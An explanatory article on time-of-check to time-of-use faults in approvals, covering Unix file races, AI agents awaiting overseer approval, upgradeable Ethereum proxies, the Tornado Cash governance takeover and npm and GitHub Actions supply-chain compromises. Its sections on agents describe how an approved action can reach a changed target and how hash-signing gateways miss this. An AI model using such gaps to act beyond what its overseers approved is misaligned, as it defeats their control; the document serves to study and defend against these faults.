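# Approving an action whose target can change after approval

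## What an approval covers and what can change afterwards

Many computer systems hold back an action until someone has agreed to it. A bank asks a customer to confirm a payment. A company reviews a new software component before allowing it into its products. An AI agent, an AI system that acts through software tools, pauses for approval before it deletes files or spends money. The overseer is the person or program that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead, and the approval is the overseer's recorded permission for one action or for a class of later ones. An approval has to name the thing the action will operate on, but what that name refers to can often change after the overseer has agreed.

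Suppose an AI assistant manages some digital tokens for its owner. It asks to deposit 100 of them in a smart contract, a program that a blockchain stores at a fixed address and runs whenever someone sends a call to that address. The overseer reads the code at the address, sees that depositors can withdraw their tokens at any time, and approves. Before the deposit runs an hour later, the contract's operator replaces the code with a version that lets only the operator withdraw. The owner loses control of the tokens even though the overseer read the original code correctly and the assistant sent exactly the request the overseer approved, with the same address and amount.

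The contract is the target of this action. Its address is the reference, which the request uses to identify the target. A file name, a web link or the version label of a software package can also serve as a reference. Check time is when the overseer inspects the target, and use time is when the action runs against it. The deposit depends on what the code does at use time, but the overseer's reading established only what it did at check time. Only the shared address connects the code the overseer read to the code that runs.

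Comparing hashes is a quick way to tell whether two pieces of code are the same. A hash is a short value that a fixed procedure computes from data. SHA-256, a common procedure, turns any input, whether one sentence or a large program, into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and in practice, changing a single character gives a different one. Two inputs can share a hash, since there are more possible inputs than hashes, but with a sound procedure such pairs are infeasible to find. An overseer who records the code's hash when checking it can later compare it with the hash of whatever is then at the address. This shows whether the code changed, but not whether the change was good.

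### The fault in file systems

Operating-system engineers call this problem time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU (TOCTTOU in older papers). It occurs when something changes between the time a program checks it and the time the program uses it. American studies of operating-system security described this class of fault in the 1970s. Bishop and Dilger's 1996 paper, *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, gave the analysis that later authors treat as standard.

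Their model case is a Unix program that runs with the administrator's rights although an ordinary user started it. The program has to save data in a file for that user, but only if the user could have written to the file unaided. It first checks whether the user may write to the file with a certain path name, which is the file's name together with the folders that lead to it. If so, the program opens the file with that path name and writes to it. But if the user has meanwhile made the path name refer to the system's password file, the program opens that file instead, because its administrator's rights allow it to. Several versions of xterm, a program that displays a command-line window, had this fault in the part that logs a session to a file.

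The permission check was correct about the file it examined, but it was a mistake to assume that the name would keep referring to that file. Bishop and Dilger break the fault into two conditions, both of which an attacker needs. The programming condition is that the program leaves an interval between two steps, the later of which relies on the earlier. The environmental condition is that someone untrusted can use that interval to change what the program relied on. In the deposit example, the hour between approval and execution meets the programming condition, and the operator's power to replace the code meets the environmental one.

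The environmental condition spreads along a chain of references. Let w(I, x) mean that someone untrusted can change what x refers to during the interval I. For a path that leads through folders d₁ to dₙ to a file f, Bishop and Dilger prove that

w(I, d₁/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f),

where ∨ means "or". One link in untrusted hands puts the whole path in untrusted hands, however well the others are protected. Contract addresses can form chains too, since a fixed address often belongs to a proxy, a contract that forwards calls to a second, replaceable one.

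A Unix program can also refer to a file through a file descriptor, a handle that the system returns when the program opens the file. The system looks up a path name again, folder by folder, at every use, but a descriptor stays tied to the file that was opened, even if another process deletes the name or attaches it to a different file. A program therefore avoids this fault if it opens the file once and then does both its checking and its writing through the descriptor. Bishop and Dilger ran a simple scanner over sendmail, a widely used mail program. It flagged 24 suspicious pairs of steps, and inspection showed that 5 of them met the programming condition. They reported one of the five, which let users expose other people's confidential files, and the next version of sendmail fixed it by changing the file's permissions through the descriptor instead of the name.

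A file's name can come to refer to a different file, or someone can alter the file's contents. A handle prevents only the first of these changes. Altered contents matter if the program is going to read the file, but not if it is about to overwrite it. A deposit resembles reading, because the contract's code determines what happens to the tokens. The overseer therefore needs assurance that the deposit will reach the same contract and that the contract will still hold the same code.

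Some checks do not use a handle. In *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Dean and Hu (2004) studied the Unix call, dating from 1979, that checks whether a user may access a file. It takes a path name because a user's access depends on every folder along the path. They proved that no sequence of such checks is safe if no single operation both checks the file and acquires it, and if the attacker can win every race. The attacker puts the permitted file in place before each check and the forbidden one before every other step. However many checks the program makes, each gives a correct answer, but the program still acquires the forbidden file. Dean and Hu point out that the same argument applies to anything a program checks in one step and acquires in another.

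Dean and Hu's defence added k further rounds of checking, so that an attacker would have to win 2k + 1 races in a row. If the chance of winning each race is p, the chance of winning them all is about p^(2k+1), which shrinks quickly as k grows. A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) broke this defence in a reply with the same main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*.

In the 2004 paper, the attack on a program without the extra rounds worked 14 times in a million attempts on one single-processor machine and 117,573 times in a million on a machine with two processors. That attacker had only the instant between two consecutive system calls, while the operator in the deposit example has an hour, so timing is hardly an obstacle.

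### When the same request picks out something else

AI agents reintroduce the interval and lengthen it, because they read, reason and act in separate steps. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) manually reviewed 66 tasks from an existing test suite for agents and judged that 56 contained a possible TOCTOU fault, in which a later tool call relied on what an earlier one had read. They counted opportunities for attack, not actual attacks. In the one environment where they timed it, the gap between the two calls averaged 1.7 seconds, but waiting for a human overseer could extend it to hours.

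Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, state the fault as a formal condition. They wrote it for agents that operate a web browser, but it fits other targets equally well. Let s_c be the state of the world at check time and s_u the state at use time. Let a be the action, and let Bind(a, s) be the concrete thing that a refers to in state s. The fault occurs when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

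In other words, the world has changed between check and use, and the same action now has a different target. The second inequality implies the first, because a is the same on both sides and the bindings can differ only if the states do. A difference between the states is harmless by itself and almost always present. For example, a blockchain's state changes with every new block of transactions, and most of those transactions have nothing to do with the contract in question.

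In the deposit example, a is "deposit 100 tokens in the contract at this address". Bind should return the code at that address, because the overseer approved the deposit based on what the code did. It then returns the old code at check time and the new code at use time, so the condition is met. If Bind returned the address instead, the two sides would be equal and the condition would not be met, even though the code had changed.

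Binding an approval to a contract's code may not be enough. Jiang and colleagues note that an action can also be bound to values, such as a price that refreshes while an agent is deciding whether to buy. Similarly, a contract's code could stay the same while the operator raises a withdrawal fee held in the contract's data. If the overseer agreed partly because the fee was zero, Bind has to return the fee as well. In general, Bind has to return everything the approval relied on, and somebody has to write that list. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls the outside facts on the list premises. The paper describes a system that checks them when an action takes effect, but its guarantee doesn't cover facts missing from the list.

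The condition compares the bindings only at check time and use time. If the operator installs different code for ten minutes and restores the original before the deposit runs, the two bindings are equal and the comparison misses the change. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule in its design for business approvals. Under that rule, a change to any fact on which a decision relied ends the permission, and restoring the old value does not bring it back. The stricter rule seems better for the deposit, since the temporary code may have altered the balances that the restored code will read.

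### Three failures that look alike

An overseer can approve one thing and see another happen in three different ways, and the deposit example can illustrate each.

In the altered request case, the overseer approves a deposit of 100 tokens, but a request for 1,000 goes out. The contract is still as the overseer saw it. In the notation above, the action that runs is no longer *a*.

The code at the address can change after approval even though the request stays exactly the same. The condition of Jiang and colleagues describes this case.

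In the case of a misdescribed target, the overseer reads source code on the operator's website, but the address has held a different program from the start. Nothing changes between check and use. The approval was already mistaken when the overseer gave it, because what the overseer saw differs from Bind(a, s_c).

Comparing hashes from check time and use time separates the cases:

| Failure | Hash of the request | Hash of the code at the address |
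|---|---|---|
| Altered request | changes | stays the same |
| Changed target | stays the same | changes |
| Misdescribed target | stays the same | stays the same |

What follows is mainly about changed targets. A mutable target is one whose code or behaviour can change while its name or address stays the same. No inspection of the request will reveal that such a target has changed.

People often confuse these failures, partly because they lead to the same complaint, that something ran which the overseer never meant to allow. Some terms also cover all of them. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents, uses "authorization–execution gap" for any divergence between what someone meant to authorize and what the agent executed. TOCTOU is also used broadly. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, apply it to a web page that rewrites a payment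 request after the user has approved it, which is an altered request. This usage is defensible, since the request changes between a check and a use.

A defence against altered requests can leave changed targets undetected. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway that computes a SHA-256 hash of the agent's call, has the user's phone sign that hash and then executes only the stored call. In their scripted trials, the gateway stopped the substitution of one call for another, which succeeded every time when the approval was not linked to the call. But the hash covers only the tool, its arguments and the circumstances of the request. In the deposit example, these stay the same when the operator changes the code, so the gateway would pass the deposit on to the new code with a valid signature.

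The older remedy for the misdescribed target is a principle called What You See Is What You Sign. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security non-profit, explains that an approval method must let users recognise the significant details of what they are authorizing. For the deposit, this would mean showing the overseer the code that is actually at the address. The operator could still replace that code afterwards.

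Real products have had both kinds of fault. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, public notices of faults that the vendor has since fixed, from three AI agent products. In 12 of them, nothing changed between approval and execution, but the approval did not match what ran, for instance because the product displayed a command without all its arguments. In the other 5, something changed after approval: the text of a script, the program a command name led to, the folder a link pointed to, the command stored in a configuration entry or, in one case, the policy that had allowed the action. Vendors gave the standard catalogue label for TOCTOU to 4 of these 5 and to none of the 12, so in practice they draw much the same distinction. The sample is too small, and its selection rules too particular, to show how common each kind of fault is.

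After an incident, it can be hard to tell whether the target changed after approval or was misdescribed when it was approved. Suppose the owner of the tokens finds harmful code at the address and wants to know whether it was there when the overseer checked. On a public blockchain, the history can show this. With an ordinary web service, only the operator may have the old version, and an overseer who didn't save a hash or copy during the check has nothing to compare with the current version.

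### Changes without an attacker

The classic file case involves an attacker, but the condition on Bind does not mention one. Lilienthal and Hong's definition allows for a change by an adversary or by some external process, and ordinary external processes can cause trouble on their own. Jiang and colleagues give the homepage of the magazine *Forbes* as an example. The page finishes loading, the agent chooses where to click, and an advertisement slides over part of that area, as happens on many sites. The click lands on the advertisement and takes the agent to another page.

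Bhadane and colleagues describe a similar case in an insurance office, where an agent may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. Everyone has acted properly and the approval was valid when the agent gave it, but it no longer covers the claim.

The operator in the deposit example might likewise be stealing the tokens, installing a faulty upgrade, or repairing a security hole that would have cost depositors their money. In each case the overseer approved code that is no longer there. The motive affects how strong a defence must be. A second check shortly before the deposit will usually catch an accidental change, which happens at a more or less arbitrary moment, but a thief can wait for the check and make the change straight after it. The motive also affects the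 consequences of rejecting the change. If the change was a repair, insisting on the code that the overseer read means insisting on the version with the security hole.

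## How the code behind a fixed blockchain address is replaced

In the deposit example, the operator replaced the code at a contract's address. Ethereum, the blockchain that most of the research concerns, doesn't literally allow this. A contract's address on Ethereum holds both code and data. Calls to the contract can change the data, but once the creator has deployed the contract (put it on the blockchain), nobody can edit the code, including the creator. This protects depositors from a dishonest operator, but it also prevents anyone from fixing a bug.

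Ethereum has no built-in way to maintain a deployed contract, so developers have made their own. *UPC Sentinel* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes the most popular method, which splits a contract in two. A proxy keeps the public address and the data, and a separate implementation contract holds the code the proxy runs. The operator replaces that code by switching the proxy to a different implementation contract, so the code in each contract never changes.

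### One deposit through a proxy

Suppose the contract that is to receive the 100 tokens works this way. The proxy is at address P and the implementation at address A. The assistant's deposit then goes through four steps:

1. The assistant sends a call to P. The call contains a four-byte code for the function it wants, here "deposit", and the amount, 100.
2. The proxy has no deposit function. When a call matches none of a contract's functions, Ethereum runs its fallback function, and the proxy's fallback function looks up an address at a set position in the proxy's data. It finds A.
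3. The proxy passes the call on with an instruction named delegatecall, which runs A's code as if it were part of the proxy. When that code adds 100 to the depositor's balance, the balance that changes is the one in P's data. The contract at A keeps no records of depositors.
4. The proxy returns the result to the assistant, which sees an ordinary reply from P.

If step 3 used an ordinary call, A's code would work on A's own data, and the operator would have to move every balance to install a new version. With delegatecall, the balances stay where they are. To upgrade, the operator deploys a new implementation at an address B and replaces A with B in the proxy's data.

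| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Address the assistant calls | P | P |
| Function and amount in the call | deposit, 100 | deposit, 100 |
| Code stored at P | forwarding code | the same forwarding code |
| Implementation address in P's data | A | B |
| Code that handles the deposit | A's | B's |

The upgrade changes one stored address, which isn't part of anything the assistant typed or the overseer approved. An overseer who hashes the code at P before and after the upgrade gets the same value twice, because P holds only the forwarding code, which hasn't changed. To notice the change, the overseer has to read the implementation's address from the proxy's data and hash the code at that address. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, Bind must return this code.

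### Who can make the change

For years, developers stored the implementation's address wherever they chose in a proxy's data. *ERC-1967*, an Ethereum technical standard, sets a fixed position for it so that outside tools can find the code that is running. It also sets positions for the admin (the address that may carry out upgrades) and for a beacon (a contract that several proxies can consult). The standard recommends, but doesn't require, that a contract record any change to these addresses in the blockchain's public log. Who may change them and how depends on the design, since the standard leaves this open, as RareSkills, a site that teaches contract programming, points out.

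In a transparent proxy, the upgrade function is in the proxy itself. The proxy handles calls from the admin and forwards everyone else's to the implementation. Calls identify a function by a four-byte code, and two differently named functions can share the same code. If the proxy treated all callers alike, one of its own functions could intercept calls that users meant for the implementation.

*ERC-1822* (Barros and Gallagher, 2019) moved the upgrade function into the implementation. The contract that sets the rules for deposits then also sets the rule for who may replace it, and an upgrade can change both. If the new code lacked the upgrade function, the proxy could never be upgraded again, so the design checks a new implementation for compatibility before accepting it. The pattern is now known as UUPS. Current versions combine it with the ERC-1967 proxy, according to *UUPS Proxy*, documentation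 from OpenZeppelin, a company that publishes widely used contract code.

A beacon proxy stores the address of a beacon and reads its implementation's address from the beacon instead of storing it. An operator can upgrade every proxy attached to the beacon by changing one entry in it. The proxies' own data doesn't change, so an overseer who watches only that data will miss the upgrade.

*ERC-2535* (Mudge, 2020) lets one address use many implementations. This design, called a diamond, keeps a table that matches each function to the contract containing its code, and its operator can replace functions one at a time. The code behind "deposit" can therefore stay exactly as the overseer read it while the code behind "withdraw" changes, so checking only the function that the assistant is about to call isn't enough. But diamonds have to be more open about changes than ERC-1967 proxies. They must log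 every change to the table and offer functions that list its current contents. A developer can also build a diamond whose table nobody can change. *ERC-8109* (Mudge, 2025), a draft, simplifies the design and keeps all of its capabilities.

An operator can also change a contract's behaviour without delegatecall. Many contracts make ordinary calls to other contracts for part of their work, such as getting a price, and store the addresses of those contracts. If the operator changes a stored address, the main contract keeps its code and its implementation but uses results from a different contract. As with Bishop and Dilger's file paths, the whole chain is replaceable if any link in it is. Ebrahimi and colleagues observe that detection tools have tended to check only a contract's immediate dependencies and not the contracts those depend on.

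In all these designs, the operator may be one person with one key, a group whose members must sign jointly, or an organisation that votes. The blockchain only checks that the right address sent the instruction.

### How many contracts have changed

Wang, He and colleagues (2025) made the largest count, in *The Dark Side of Upgrades*, using past transactions and compiled contract code from Ethereum and BSC, a compatible blockchain associated with the exchange Binance. They first listed every contract that had used delegatecall to run more than one other contract. They kept only those that take the other contract's address from their own stored data, because an address written into the code can't change and the caller chooses any address that arrives with the call. They then followed each stored address through the transaction history and recorded every change.

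The census included 830,387 upgradeable contracts, of which 83,085 had changed their code. It covers the first 18 million blocks of Ethereum and the first 32 million of BSC, both of which end in the second half of 2023, so contracts deployed since then are missing.

The method drops any contract that has only ever run one implementation, which is normal for a proxy before its first upgrade, so the two totals can't be read as a one-in-ten chance that an upgradeable contract will change. An earlier dataset that Wang and colleagues checked is much smaller but gives a better indication. Of its 1,660 proxies, 1,523 (91.7%) had never performed an upgrade. Most proxies an overseer meets will probably keep their code for a long time, but the overseer can't infer much about any particular one from this, since its operator can decide to upgrade it at any moment.

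Only 24,955 of the 83,085 changed contracts, or 30%, follow ERC-1967 or ERC-1822. The share is low in large part because many of the non-standard contracts are copies. Wang and colleagues counted only 20,902 upgrade chains, the distinct sequences of implementations that contracts have gone through. On Ethereum, 55,579 of the changed contracts keep the implementation's address at a simple, non-standard position, yet they share just 750 chains. Wallets often work like this, with thousands of customers' contracts running the same code. Contracts that follow the two standards account for about 88% of all chains.

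The census misses some kinds of change. It can't fully trace contracts, such as diamonds, that keep implementation addresses in a table indexed by function. It also leaves out contracts that swap a module they reach by an ordinary call, and the rare contracts whose creators erased them and put new code at the same address.

Some of the recorded changes look like mismanagement. In 97 cases the new address held no executable code, and in 47 it was the zero address, which left the contract unable to work. Another 1,867 upgrades returned a contract to an implementation it had used before, a change that a comparison of hashes can miss.

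### What went wrong after upgrades

Wang and colleagues collected 37 security incidents involving upgradeable contracts from four public databases. The incidents run from July 2017 to October 2024 and involved more than $400 million. That total includes about $110 million belonging to the lending service Aave, which was not lost but was inaccessible for a week after an upgrade removed a function that other contracts relied on.

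In 14 of the incidents, more than in any other category, someone installed malicious code. These incidents cost $115 million. Most began with the theft of a private key, the secret number that lets its holder act for an address. In the largest, in October 2024, attackers stole about $58 million from the lending service Radiant. Radiant required several signatures for an upgrade, but the attackers had obtained several keys. At Wilder World, a virtual-world project, control of one governing contract let attackers upgrade eight others. The February 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, which happened after the study period, also involved a replaced implementation.

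An overseer could have correctly judged the people behind Radiant or Wilder World to be honest, but the approval also depended on the operator's keys. The operator's character mattered at Meerkat Finance, which lost about $32 million in March 2021 in what Wang and colleagues classify as a "rug pull", a theft by the project's own operators.

Some attackers replaced all of a contract's code, which stops its normal functions and soon attracts attention. Others added to the original code, so the contract still worked as users expected. A small test deposit would not have revealed the change.

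The remaining 23 incidents came from mistakes, which attackers then often exploited. In 12 of them, the upgraded code had a faulty rule, such as one at SafeMoon that let nearly anyone create new tokens. Others arose because an upgrade keeps the old data. A program finds each item in a contract's data by its position, and the data doesn't record what each item means. At EFVault, one position held the maximum permitted deposit, a very large number. The next version of the code used the same position for a multiplier in its valuations, but nobody updated the stored number. The contract then calculated enormous profits, and the project lost about $5.1 million. Reading the new code alone might not have revealed the fault, which came from combining that code with the old data.

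The most costly incident happened without any upgrade to the victims' contracts. In November 2017, many wallets made by the company Parity depended on one shared implementation, which its developers had deployed without claiming ownership. An outsider became its owner and destroyed it, permanently locking about $155 million in the wallets. Each wallet still stored the correct address, but there was no longer any code there.

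Wang and colleagues also searched their census for signs of similar trouble and reported 31,407 issues. Nearly two thirds of these, 19,619, were contracts that left ERC-1967's position for the admin empty, often because their developers let the contract's general owner carry out upgrades. Another 3,065 were upgrades more worrying for depositors, because they introduced code letting the owner or some chosen account move assets out of the contract. They accept that such code can have legitimate uses, and they didn't establish how many of these upgrades were harmful.

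### What block explorers showed

People usually look up a proxy's address on a block explorer, a website that presents a blockchain's records in readable form, rather than read the proxy's stored data themselves. Explorers such as Etherscan try to recognise proxies and show the implementation's code next to the proxy's. Wang and colleagues compared the upgrades they had traced with what the explorers displayed.

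Etherscan and its counterpart for BSC failed to recognise 64,273 of the 83,085 upgraded contracts, or 77%, and showed only part of the code in use for another 724. UpgradeHub, a website built to track upgrades, had no history for 78,644 of the 83,085. This is mainly because these tools are designed to find one proxy with one implementation at a familiar position, and many contracts in the census are arranged differently. As with the 30% figure, copies probably inflate these numbers, since a tool that doesn't recognise one wallet design will miss every wallet of that design.

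In 319 cases, all on Ethereum, the explorer displayed code that the contract wasn't running. This can happen because the explorer looks first at the position that the standard prescribes, but the proxy can take its implementation from somewhere else. A dishonest operator can use this to show visitors harmless code, but the mismatch isn't always meant to deceive. In the example that Wang and colleagues print, a developer explains in a comment that the address is at the standard position so that Etherscan will pick up the contract's list of functions. Either way, the code an overseer sees on the screen isn't the code that will handle the deposit.

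Ebrahimi and colleagues built a better detector of upgradeable proxies. It works on compiled code, which is useful because most contracts' developers don't publish the source. It first checks past transactions for a call that the contract passed on unchanged, and then analyses whether the call's destination can change. On one of two test collections, every contract it labelled an upgradeable proxy was one, and it found 99.3% of those present. It can only judge proxies that someone has used at least once. Even when it correctly identifies an upgradeable proxy, the overseer still doesn't know what code the proxy will run an hour later.

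### Tornado Cash, May 2023

Tornado Cash is a service on Ethereum that mixes many people's deposits so that outsiders can't easily trace them. Holders of its token, TORN, govern part of it by voting on proposals through a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). Each proposal refers to a contract, and if the vote succeeds, the governance system runs the code at that contract's address.

On 20 May 2023, the members approved a proposal that closely resembled one they had accepted before. According to the newsletter writer Molly White, its stated purpose was to penalise participants who had cheated. Its contract had one function that the earlier contract lacked, which allowed it to delete itself. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), reports that after the vote, the attacker had the contract delete itself and then put different code in its place.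 OpenZeppelin (2023), in a review of that quarter's incidents, notes that the new code was at the same address that the governance system had approved.

The new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes. Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* put the total number of legitimate votes at about 700,000, so the attacker now controlled the DAO.

Feichtinger and colleagues classify this attack as a disguised proposal, and the description did mislead the voters. A more careful reading before the vote could have shown only that the contract was able to delete itself, which should have been reason enough to reject the proposal. No inspection could have found the code that created the votes, because it wasn't at the address yet. The attack also needed the code at that address to change after the vote.

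Simulating a proposal during the vote has the same limit. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that simulates a DAO proposal before it takes effect and compares its actions with its description. Among more than 10,000 executed proposals, they identified 69 that showed clear malicious intent, nine of which the affected projects have confirmed. But a simulation runs whatever code is at the address at the time, and during the Tornado Cash vote that was still the original code.

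Published estimates of the loss vary by a factor of about three, although they concern the same tokens. The attacker took 483,000 TORN from the governance system. Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, an analysis for the security firm Halborn, valued them at $2,173,500, or $4.50 each, but the attacker received much less. The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) reported a day after the vote that 379,000 of the tokens had sold for $680,000. That is about $1.80 each, presumably because such a large sale drove the price down. OpenZeppelin's figure is about $750,000, and White's is $1.1 million. At the end of that week, Fortune (2023) put the loss at more than $1 million. By then the attacker had sold about 470,000 TORN and had sent 572 ether, Ethereum's currency, through Tornado Cash to hide the trail. The ether was worth roughly $1 million at that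 week's exchange rate, which is probably the best estimate of the attacker's gain.

The attacker then proposed to hand back control, and the members approved this by a large majority on 26 May. The code behind the service's main pools couldn't be upgraded, so users' deposits there were never at risk. But the DAO could upgrade a smaller pool on another blockchain, Gnosis Chain, which put about 500 ether at risk. A seven-day delay on upgrades gave depositors there time to withdraw.

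### Two changes to Ethereum's rules

In 2024, Ethereum adopted EIP-6780, a rule that closed the route used against Tornado Cash. Dedaub's *Removal of SELFDESTRUCT* (2023), a study for the Ethereum Foundation, explains that a contract with a self-destruct function could previously erase its own code at any time, but under EIP-6780 can do so only within the transaction that created it. If it tries later, it sends away its ether but keeps its code and data. The Tornado Cash proposal erased itself after the vote, so under the new rule the approved code would have stayed at its address. The rule would also have preserved Parity's shared implementation.

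The remaining exception hardly affects approvals, since an overseer cannot inspect a contract that is created and erased within one transaction. *EIP-8246* (Bylica, 2026) proposes a further change to self-destruction, but only to what happens to a contract's ether. Self-destruction would still erase a contract within the transaction that created it.

EIP-6780 changed how existing contracts behaved. In the public discussion of the proposal, one project's developers objected that most of their functions would stop working and that users' funds would be locked indefinitely. They had deliberately chosen contracts without an upgrade mechanism, and they argued that breaking such contracts would push developers towards upgradeable ones. Checking a contract's code therefore assumes that the blockchain's own rules, which also determine what the contract does, will stay the same. Rule changes are public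 and rare, so they are a much smaller risk to a deposit than an operator with an upgrade key.

EIP-6780 doesn't affect proxies, because a proxy's operator changes a stored address without erasing anything. This works as it did before 2024. Proxies were already far more common than the method EIP-6780 removed, in which a contract erased itself and came back with different code at the same address.

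A later change extended replaceable code from contracts to ordinary Ethereum accounts. An ordinary account belongs to whoever holds its private key and, until recently, contained no code. *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) proposed letting the holder sign an authorization that places a pointer to a contract in the account. A call to the account then runs that contract's code. The feature went live on 7 May 2025, according to the glossary entry *EIP-7702* by the security firm Zealynx. The pointer remains until the holder signs a new authorization, which can direct the account to different code or remove the pointer.

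An overseer can therefore no longer assume that nothing runs at an ordinary account's address. Suppose the assistant asks to send ether to a colleague's account. The account has no code when the overseer checks it, so the overseer approves the request as a simple payment. If the colleague signs an authorization before the payment arrives, the payment will also run a program.

The pointer can also lead to a proxy. Some wallet makers recommend this because it lets them improve the wallet without asking every customer for a new signature. The customer signs once, for the proxy's address, and the wallet's maker can later change the implementation behind that address. The account's own address and its pointer stay the same.

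## How a package name or version tag comes to stand for different code

A proxy contract stores one address that determines which code runs. Ordinary software projects keep lists of such references. Most programs consist largely of packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish for common jobs such as reading dates or sending web requests. A project's files usually give only the name of each package it needs, called a dependency, and the versions it will accept. A program called an installer later uses this information to fetch the code.

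### From a version range to files

The largest registry, or public collection of packages, is npm, which serves the programming language JavaScript. It held more than 3 million packages and 25 million releases in September 2024, according to *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025).

An npm version has three numbers, as in 1.4.0. Under a convention called semantic versioning, the publisher raises the last number for a bug fix, the middle one for a new feature and the first one for a change that could break programs relying on the old behaviour. Moving from 1.4.0 to 1.5.0 should therefore be safe, but npm doesn't check that the publisher has followed the convention. A project can require one exact version or accept a range, such as anything from 1.4.0 up to but not including 2.0.0. When a developer adds a package, npm writes a range of this kind by default.

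Installation then goes through these steps:

1. The installer reads the project's list of dependencies.
2. For each name, it looks in the registry for the newest release that fits the range at that moment.
3. It downloads the release and reads that package's own list of dependencies.
4. It does the same for every package on the new list, and continues until no requirement is left. If two packages need incompatible versions of a third, npm installs both versions.

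Suppose an overseer approves package A for a project that requires exactly version 2.1.0 of it. A needs package B and accepts any compatible version. On Monday the overseer reads the code of both packages and finds nothing wrong. On Wednesday B's publisher releases version 1.5.0, which uses another package, C. On Thursday a colleague installs the project on a new computer.

| | Monday | Thursday |
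|---|---|---|
| The project's requirement | A, exactly 2.1.0 | A, exactly 2.1.0 |
| A's requirement | B, from 1.4.0 to below 2.0.0 | B, from 1.4.0 to below 2.0.0 |
| Newest version of B in the registry | 1.4.2 | 1.5.0 |
| What the installer fetches | A 2.1.0, B 1.4.2 | A 2.1.0, B 1.5.0, C 1.0.0 |

Although nobody edited the project between Monday and Thursday and A is unchanged, the colleague receives a version of B that the overseer never read and a package the overseer has never heard of. If the action is "install this project", the change shows up only if Bind returns the complete set of fetched files. A lockfile, which records the exact outcome of one installation, would have kept B at 1.4.2 until someone generated a new lockfile.

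In practice, B is rarely a single package. In a sample of 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm, He and colleagues found that the median project listed 11 dependencies for its finished product, which brought in about 150 more. When development tools were included, the medians rose to 23 listed dependencies and 848 brought in by them. An overseer who reviews every dependency on the project's own list has therefore reviewed only a small fraction of what the installer fetches.

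Stricter version requirements in the project's own list don't help much. He and colleagues simulated a year of installations for 20,000 packages and projects, once with their real requirements and once with every direct dependency pinned, or fixed to an exact version. Pinning reduced the median number of links in the dependency graph that would automatically accept a new release only from 65 to 60. In projects with about 500 or more dependencies, pinning the direct ones even increased exposure to malicious updates, which He and colleagues attribute to how npm resolves dependencies.

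A package's code can be used during installation, because npm automatically runs any setup script in a package after fetching it. A harmful release can therefore do damage before anyone starts the program that depends on it.

### A new release inside an approved range

Axios is an npm package that JavaScript programs use to send web requests. It has more than 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other npm packages depend on it, according to *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring company Datadog. On 31 March 2026, an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account published two releases, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, with version numbers that look like those of routine bug fixes.

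Version 1.14.1 of axios had the same source code as 1.14.0. The only meaningful change was a new dependency, a package first published on npm the day before with a name similar to that of a well-known package. Its setup script installed a program for controlling the computer remotely. Like package C in the example, this dependency reached people who had approved something else.

Whether a project received the attacker's release depended on how its developers had written their requirement. Tafani-Dereeper gives examples for anyone who ran the installer during the attack:

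| Versions of axios the project accepted | Could the installer fetch a malicious release? |
|---|---|
| exactly 0.30.3 | no |
| 1.13.4 and later bug fixes to 1.13 | no |
| 1.14.0 and later bug fixes to 1.14 | yes, 1.14.1 |
| 1.13.6 and anything later below 2.0.0 | yes, 1.14.1 |

Projects that accepted only bug fixes to 1.13 escaped because the attacker didn't publish one. The range itself would have let it in.

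*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the Axios project's own timeline. Version 1.14.1 appeared at 00:21 UTC. At around 01:00, people outside the project noticed the compromise and reported it on the project's GitHub page, but the attacker used one developer's stolen account to delete their reports. At 01:38 another developer on the project publicly pointed out the deletions and contacted npm. npm removed both compromised releases at 03:15, just under three hours after version 1.14.1 appeared.

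The number of computers affected is harder to establish. At an even rate, 100 million downloads a week comes to about 1.7 million while 1.14.1 was available. That figure includes every version of axios, so there must have been fewer malicious downloads. Bugs in the attacker's Windows and Linux programs also limited what those programs could do. *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirms both version numbers and the added dependency.

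### Version tags that someone moves

On npm, a publisher can't reuse a version number for different files, so 1.14.1 always referred to the same files. Much other software identifies versions less strictly. Git, which most developers use to store their source code, saves each recorded state of a project as a commit and identifies it by a hash. Since hashes are hard to read, maintainers attach tags such as "v1.0.0" to the commits they release. Anyone with sufficient rights to the project can later move a tag to a different commit.

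This matters most for automated builds. GitHub, the largest site for hosting Git projects, has a service, GitHub Actions, that tests, builds and publishes software whenever its developers change it. The developers describe the job in a workflow file, which can use components, called actions, that other people maintain. The file identifies each action by its project and, most often, a tag. GitHub looks up the tag each time the workflow runs, and the run often has access to passwords and publishing keys.

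Trivy is an Aqua Security program that searches software for known security holes, and many workflows run it through an action. According to Aqua Security's timeline, an attacker moved 76 of that action's 77 version tags, and all 7 tags of a companion action, to malicious commits at about 17:43 UTC on 19 March 2026. Developers who had approved version 0.33.0, for example, still had that version named in their workflow files, but the next run fetched code that collected credentials and sent them to the attacker.

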